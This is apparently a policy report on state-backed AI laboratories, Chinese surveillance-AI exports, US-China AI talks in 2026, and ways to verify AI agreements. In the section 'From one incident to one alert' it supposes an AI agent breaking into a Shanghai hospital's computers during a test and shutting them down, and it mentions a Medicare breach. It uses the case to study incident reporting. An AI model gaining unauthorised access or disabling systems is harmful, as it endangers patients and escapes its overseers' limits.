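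The deal has raised questions about accountability in Washington too. In the July rule, the administration promises to review licence applications involving MGX favourably. MGX had earlier invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, testify about the rule. This sequence doesn't prove that MGX received favourable treatment because of the investment, since the administration had other reasons, including Emirati support in the war with Iran. But legislators need the power to demand documents in cases like this.

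The danger is similar but smaller in democracies. If the Indian government took a stake in Sarvam while also supplying its chips and buying its services, a newspaper that used Sarvam's model to investigate ministers might worry about losing access. Kalash's passive fund is meant to prevent this. He also wants the public to get benefits besides dividends, such as cheap compute for universities, shared technical standards and access for safety researchers. These would spread power within the country more directly than a shareholding would, because they would give people outside the government and the company the means to build and test AI.

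Apertus goes furthest towards spreading power. Anyone can download it, and a critic of the Swiss government can use it as freely as a minister can. But nobody can withdraw it from someone who misuses it. That is easy to accept for a model well behind the frontier, but would be much harder to accept for one that could help make weapons.

### Do Chinese exports spread authoritarian practice?

The best evidence is about facial recognition, not the models that national programmes now want to build. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. The data collection started from sources gathered for a Carnegie Endowment report and then extended to company websites and news reports, with people checking every deal that software found. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed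 by the United States with 215.

Both countries sold to both kinds of regime. Among the 100 largest economies, the average mature democracy had made 1.6 deals with Chinese suppliers, and the average autocracy or weak democracy 2.2. For American suppliers the figures were 2.4 and 0.8. But democracies are richer and buy more of most things, so Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI with 16 categories of other advanced goods, such as those related to robotics and genomics. They asked whether China was more likely to sell to autocracies in surveillance AI specifically:

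tilt = (gap between autocracies and democracies in surveillance AI) − (the same gap in other advanced goods)

Each gap is the difference in the probability that China sells to a country at all, after adjusting for factors such as the size of its economy. The tilt was 22 percentage points for China and about −1.5 points, or practically zero, for the United States. But the estimates are imprecise, with standard errors that imply likely ranges of about 2 to 42 points for China and −17 to 14 for the United States. Because these ranges overlap, the difference between the two exporters is less certain than China's tilt.

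The timing of purchases makes repression a more plausible motive. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest, and imports showed no sign of rising beforehand. The pattern did not appear in mature democracies or in imports of China's other advanced goods. This fits the finding that police in China bought more facial recognition technology after protests.

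The purchases also coincided with less fair elections and other signs of political decline. This is weaker evidence that the technology caused the decline, because a government frightened by protests may buy cameras and harass the opposition as parts of the same plan. It might have harassed the opposition even without the cameras.

In *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Ünver and Ertan tested the idea that autocracies import AI from China and democracies from the United States, and found that both exporters sell to both kinds of regime. In a later article, *Democratization, state capacity and developmental correlates of international artificial intelligence trade* (2024), they found that Chinese exports were not associated with democratic decline in the importing countries, and that the decline others attribute to Chinese AI also appeared among countries that imported from the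 United States.

| | Beraja and colleagues | Ünver and Ertan |
|---|---|---|
| What they study | Surveillance AI deals, 2008–2021 | Imports of AI and other high technology, 2010–2020 |
| What they compare | Surveillance AI with other advanced goods from the same exporter | Importers of Chinese technology with importers of American technology |
| Political measure | Unrest in the year of purchase, and the quality of elections | Movement towards democracy or autocracy over the decade |
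| Explanation they favour | Regimes buy tools for political control | Poorer countries buy Chinese, richer ones buy American |

The findings on who buys what are compatible, because China can sell to both kinds of regime and still sell surveillance AI more readily to autocracies, as the averages of 1.6 and 2.2 deals suggest. The disagreement over political effects is harder to resolve. The "AI/high-tech" category includes many products unrelated to policing, which could hide an effect of facial recognition. But if countries that buy from the United States decline just as much, the seller's nationality is unlikely to be the cause.

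The main unsettled question is how far low income explains which countries buy Chinese surveillance AI. Ünver and Ertan find that Chinese exports cluster in countries with a low GDP per person. Beraja and colleagues adjust their basic comparisons for a country's total GDP, but a country such as India can have a large economy and a low average income. Comparing surveillance AI with other Chinese goods removes part of the problem, because poor countries buy those too, but an income effect would remain if Chinese cameras were an unusually good bargain compared with Chinese robots. Repeating the analysis with income per person and actual prices would help, but Beraja and colleagues could find the value of only about 5 per cent of deals.

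There is even less evidence on whether subsidies are responsible, because none of these studies compared subsidised exporters with unsubsidised ones. Chinese AI companies get generous public support, and police contracts at home helped some of them start exporting. Beraja and colleagues checked whether China was simply selling to the countries that receive its aid. Adjusting for aid reduced the tilt only from 22.2 to 21.8 points, so aid explains almost none of it.

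Chinese exports of surveillance AI probably help some autocratic governments, especially in years of unrest, but nobody has shown that they turn democracies into autocracies. Findings about surveillance exports also may not carry over to language models. A camera network is a tool for watching people, whereas a Chinese open-weight model is a general tool that developers abroad can download and retrain, even if some censorship has been trained into it.

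American companies also sell AI to autocracies. The median Chinese surveillance deal with a known price was worth $22.5 million. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, which American companies are equipping for a closed autocracy, will cost over 300 times as much, by Epoch AI's estimate. Stargate is not a surveillance system, but the Emirati authorities could use some of its capacity for surveillance. The US government could make G42's next approval depend on a ban on such use and on inspections by people independent of G42, and has until about April to decide.

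## How do state-backed programmes affect international agreements on AI?

State-backed programmes make a worldwide agreement on AI harder to reach, because each one gives one more government something to lose from it. They are less of an obstacle to limiting the most dangerous systems, which for now depends mainly on the United States and China. In autumn 2026 those two governments agreed to hold regular talks and to open a channel for AI incidents. According to the US Treasury, they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. These commitments don't limit what anyone may build, and neither government has explained how it would check on the other.

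### Whose consent is needed?

A government with no laboratory of its own loses nothing by agreeing to almost any limit on frontier AI. Once it has paid for a laboratory or a half-finished data centre, it will consider how a limit would affect that investment. It may want an exemption or compensation, and holding out could get it better terms.

But most of these governments could not block an agreement. Belfield points out that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the one for nuclear material. Each product that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A country that depends on those suppliers could lose access to chips even if it refused to sign. The governments whose consent matters most are therefore those that host the suppliers, plus China.

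The Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers issued a joint statement supporting a UN role in governing military AI and further talks on export controls, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad, relaying the South China Morning Post. The Dutch minister, whose country is home to the chip-machine maker ASML, also opposed an American bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and said export controls were for his own country to decide.

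International agreements on AI increasingly depend on China's consent. Alibaba is training its next flagship model on chips it designed, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's, according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). The less these laboratories need foreign chips, the less other countries can gain by threatening to withhold them.

State ownership also changes what a government can offer. To keep a promise to China that US laboratories would stop at a certain level of capability, an American president would need a new law or the companies' cooperation, and the companies could sue. A government that owns its laboratory can order it to stop. But it is less likely to make the promise, because it would give up the laboratory's profits and military uses. In Abu Dhabi, for example, the security chief controls G42, so he would in effect be negotiating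 about his own company.

### Four forums and few obligations

| Forum | Who takes part | What binds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 40 experts on the panel; all UN members may join the dialogue | Nothing; the panel reports and governments talk | The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026; it scheduled dialogues for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027 |
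| World AI Cooperation Organization | China, as host, and states that choose to join | China proposed it for cooperation and coordinating rules, not for inspecting laboratories | Opened in Shanghai in July 2026 |
| AI summits | 28 countries and the EU at the first, in Britain in 2023; more than 80 countries endorsed the 2026 text in Delhi | Nothing; companies have made voluntary promises | Switzerland plans to host the next one in 2027 |
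| Council of Europe convention on AI | Signatories include the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan, but not China | Duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, for states that ratify | At the start of 2026 it was still short of the five ratifications it needs |

Each forum lacks full backing from the countries with the most capable laboratories. China is not part of the Council of Europe convention. The United States voted against appointing the UN panel, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump told the November meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The United States and China both signed the declarations from the first summit and the Delhi summit, but these contain no enforceable commitments.

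A country can join all four forums, so they compete for attention and loyalty rather than exclusive membership. China offers training places and cheap models, while the United States offers chips, which it has already used to get the UAE to cut its AI ties with China. Small countries may get better terms because both powers want their support. The danger is that the forums will adopt different definitions of a serious incident or a dangerous model, and each government will choose the definition that places the fewest demands on the laboratory it has funded.

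State ownership can also exempt a laboratory from these rules. The Council of Europe convention does not apply to national defence and lets members exempt activities that protect national security. The UN panel may study only non-military AI. A government that turned a company into a defence project could therefore remove the company's models from the scope of both.

A related problem arose at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back models whose risks they could not control. The 16 included G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre of the Abu Dhabi government. The institute made its promise as if it were a private company, and no government had a duty to enforce it.

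### What the United States and China agreed in September

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI of Trump's second term during trade negotiations. A Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman said the talks took place in the eighth round of economic consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the talks.

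The presidents endorsed further talks during Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet "by November", and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House also claimed an agreement to call AI "super intelligence". Xinhua, China's state news agency, announced the same dialogue and channel in *Urgent* (2026), but called the subject "artificial intelligence" and mentioned no agreement on terminology. It said the next round would be in November.

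The two texts make the same promises but use different names. This would hardly matter if either text defined an incident, but neither does. Almost any software failure could count as an incident under the American legal definition of "super intelligence", while nothing could count yet under the term as researchers use it. Negotiators will do better to define an incident by its effects, such as unauthorised access to a foreign computer.

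Holding the AI dialogue within the trade talks helps because Bessent and He meet often and can exchange concessions. But it also ties AI safety to tariffs, so the AI talks might stop if the trade truce collapsed. The truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

US and Chinese defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November. But a memorandum on preventing accidents has moved slowly because American officials disagree about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

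In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The September texts do not mention testing. A week after the speech, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

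### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The new American restrictions on remote access to chips took effect the same day, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The three public accounts of what the presidents agreed about AI differ.

Trump told NBC that the US and China both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that "we didn't get into the definition" of "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

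Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said China and the United States should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The Chinese summary included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for the overall relationship, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

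Bessent gave the most specific account, on television the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes both phrases from the same sentence, but they describe different rules. The first would require a person to approve every strike, while the second would allow a person to approve a whole campaign and let software choose the targets. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* makes the same point and notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems. The 20-second reviews of targets chosen by Israel's Lavender system suggest that even a human check on every target may provide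 little oversight.

VOA reports that Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI appears in no written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It goes further than the one Joe Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so it can make decisions faster than its enemies. A commander under attack might approve whatever the machine recommends, and the agreement is too vague to forbid this.

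China and the United States had confirmed 27 November for the next round of their AI dialogue, according to United Daily News. On 24 November, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. As of 4 December, when a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman attacked American export controls as a "technological iron curtain", neither government seemed to have published a result. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

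VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He is probably right about limits on development, but he may be too pessimistic about the incident channel, which requires little of either side and would not oblige them to slow down.

### From one incident to one alert

Suppose an agent from an American laboratory breaks into a hospital's computers in Shanghai during a test and shuts some of them down. Several things would have to happen before Beijing received a useful warning:

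1. The laboratory has to notice. OpenAI took weeks to find the Medicare breach.
2. It has to tell its government. No federal law requires this, and California's might not cover a break-in that injured nobody. If the laboratory were Chinese, the 2023 measures would not apply to a model it used only in-house.
3. Officials have to decide whether the incident is serious enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects a high threshold, such as an accidental attack that closes a hospital. The consultant Paul Triolo suggests a lower one, under which any agent that gained unauthorised access in either country could trigger an alert.
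4. They have to establish whether it was an accident. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. An alert about an accident is a warning, but an alert about an attack is a confession or an accusation.
5. Someone has to have the authority to send the alert. The Treasury leads the dialogue, the intelligence director chairs Trump's AI task force, and the Pentagon has its own line to China's military. Any of them could delay a message by claiming it as their responsibility.
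6. Someone in Beijing has to answer, believe the message and pass enough detail to the hospital to fix the flaw. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The Medicare warning reached Australia 83 days after the break-in, which would be too late to help in a crisis. The governments could speed up warnings by requiring laboratories to report within 24 hours to a named technical office, which could send a first alert without a minister's approval. That alert could give only the address of the affected computer, the time and the flaw, with no information about the model. Triolo also wants dedicated technical staff, and says the channel will last only if both sides protect the sensitive information they exchange. Sisson thinks an incident that threatened the control of nuclear weapons should go quickly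 to both leaders.

A state-owned laboratory would make step 2 easier, since the government might know at once, but it would make step 4 much harder. In international law, a state is generally responsible for what its own agencies do, but not for what a private company does on its own initiative. If a private laboratory's agent shut down the hospital, the president could blame the company and offer help. If the agent belonged to a government laboratory, he would have to admit that his own state was responsible, and the Chinese army might not believe it was an accident. Governments that run their own laboratories therefore have a greater need for the channel, but also more reason to stay silent.

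### Are state laboratories easier to inspect?

Inspectors might find a single national laboratory easier to examine than several private ones, because they would deal with one owner and one set of buildings, and no company could go to court to protect its trade secrets. A government that wanted to prove its good faith could simply let the inspectors in.

A government that wanted to cheat on an agreement would also have advantages over a private company. It could classify the records, prosecute anyone who talked and order its own regulator to certify false figures. A company has competitors and foreign customers who may notice something odd.

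States have more to lose from openness about AI when it has military uses. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) explain in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that inspectors can count explosives without making them less powerful, but a cyber weapon loses most of its value once the other side knows about it. A state laboratory that builds hacking tools will resist any inspection that might reveal them.

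Inspectors could get round part of this problem by checking chips instead of models. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded questions to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the inspectors learn nothing about the content of its work. If a share *p* of the chips is secretly in use and inspectors question *n* of them, their chance of finding at least one is

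1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1 per cent of a data centre's chips are in secret use, querying 300 chips at random gives a 95 per cent chance of catching one, whether the centre has ten thousand chips or a million. If the share is 0.1 per cent, inspectors need to query about 3,000. Some chips will also respond slowly for innocent reasons, so inspectors should follow up a missed response with a visit rather than an accusation.

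The method works only on chips that inspectors know about, and a state could keep smuggled or domestically made chips at an undeclared site. The size of leading training sites offers some protection, because satellites can see them. Belfield estimates that a leading training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people uses. This protection will disappear if developers learn to spread training over many small sites or to do it with much less compute.

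### Can autocracies be held to agreements?

The Soviet Union gives the best reason to doubt that a state will keep an agreement that restricts its own programme. It helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development and possession of such weapons. It then expanded its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and was run partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian medical research.

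In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989, was the first senior insider to reveal the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme. No local newspaper or court could have exposed it earlier. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the cause of the deaths only in 1992.

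The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government behaved differently when others could check its compliance. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, while each side's inspectors watched. The Soviet leadership kept this treaty during the same years it was breaking the convention, so the type of regime cannot explain the difference.

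Inspection is a better explanation, though not the only one. Missiles are larger and easier to count than germ cultures, which a few people can carry in a flask. The Soviet leaders may also have accepted inspectors only because they already meant to keep the missile treaty. But the treaty's later history supports this explanation. The inspections ended in 2001, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new missile. Russia denied the accusation.

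A frontier data centre is as visible as a missile factory, but a finished model is easier to hide than a germ culture. Other countries could therefore probably hold an autocracy to a limit on large training runs, but not to a promise about how it uses the models it already has. Inspectors must also be able to visit undeclared sites. Before 1991, Iraq passed regular nuclear inspections at its declared sites while running a secret weapons programme.

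In 2015 Xi Jinping and Barack Obama promised that neither government would steal business secrets through hacking. That agreement is the closest to the present talks, and it had no inspectors either. Security companies saw a fall in such thefts, though the fall had begun before the promise, and in 2018 a senior NSA official said that China was breaking the agreement. The Shenzhen agreement on military AI also lacks inspectors and is not in writing.

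Unlike autocracies, democracies usually break agreements in public and after an election. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran, an autocracy, accepted strict limits on enriching uranium. Inspections held it to its promises, and international inspectors repeatedly reported that it was keeping within the main limits. Trump, who had campaigned against the deal, withdrew the United States in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later.

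In July 2001, George W. Bush's administration rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. It argued that the system would not catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets.

An open withdrawal is less dangerous than a secret breach because other countries can respond to it, but the possibility of withdrawal still makes agreements harder to reach. A Chinese negotiator asked to close a data centre permanently will want to know what happens after the next American election. A treaty approved by two-thirds of the Senate would be more durable than a presidential promise, though much harder to obtain. The parties could also make concessions in steps, so that neither gives up much more than it has already received.

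### What each design would demand of state laboratories

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare several ways to govern military AI. Under non-proliferation, the leading countries would keep the technology, stop it from spreading and agree on norms for its use. Verified limits would restrict everyone's development and involve intrusive monitoring. In an international monopoly, one shared organisation would do all the most advanced work. They also discuss a fourth outcome, domination by one country, which could happen without any agreement.

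Belfield's proposals could support the first two. An International AI Agency would set common safeguards and check whether each country's regulation meets them. A Secure Chips Agreement would then let only countries with certified regulation import the best chips. The agreement would start with a serial number for every chip and an international register, and add random audits later.

| Design | A state laboratory in a leading country | A state laboratory elsewhere |
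|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | Continues, but guards its models against theft and follows rules on their use | Gives up frontier training and admits inspectors |
| Verified limits | Stops at the agreed level and admits inspectors | The same |
| International monopoly | Hands its frontier work, and probably its best chips, to the shared organisation | Gives up any frontier plans, perhaps in return for a vote and a share of the benefits |
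| International AI Agency | Obeys a national regulator whose work the agency checks | The same |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Registers its chips and accounts for their use | The same, and loses imports if its country is not certified |

Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that non-proliferation is the only one of the three main options with a strong precedent. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave special status to countries that had tested a bomb before 1967. If governments expected an AI treaty to set a similar cut-off, they would have a reason to build a state laboratory quickly to qualify. Negotiators could reduce this incentive by setting the cut-off date in the past.

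Verified limits would do more to prevent accidents and races, because they would also bind those in the lead. But Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The missile treaty is consistent with this finding, because both sides kept other missiles that could reach the same targets. Frontier AI has no such substitute, so the United States and China would give up more than the parties to that treaty did, unless both believed that the next models would be too dangerous for anyone to control.

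An international monopoly on frontier AI training would need less intrusive monitoring. If all such training outside the shared organisation were illegal, inspectors would only have to detect large training runs, not judge whether they were safe. The United States proposed something similar for atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and the plan failed. Countries forming an AI monopoly would likewise have to agree on who gives up their laboratory first, and the monopoly would create the concentration of power that critics of a single national project fear. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too soon to know which design is most feasible.

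Belfield's plan is the easiest to start, because a chip register is useful under any of these designs. It would let a country such as Malaysia earn chip imports by regulating well, whereas the American chip rule of November requires it to apply for licences.

The plan's weak point is its dependence on national regulation. Belfield wrote in September 2024, when a US executive order required companies to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the international agency would now have little federal regulation to certify in the United States, which has the strongest laboratories.

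State laboratories raise a further difficulty because the government that regulates them also owns them. The agency should certify a country only if its regulator can stop a state laboratory without permission from the officials who run the laboratory. China would probably fail that test today, as would the United States if it ran a secret project under the president's control.
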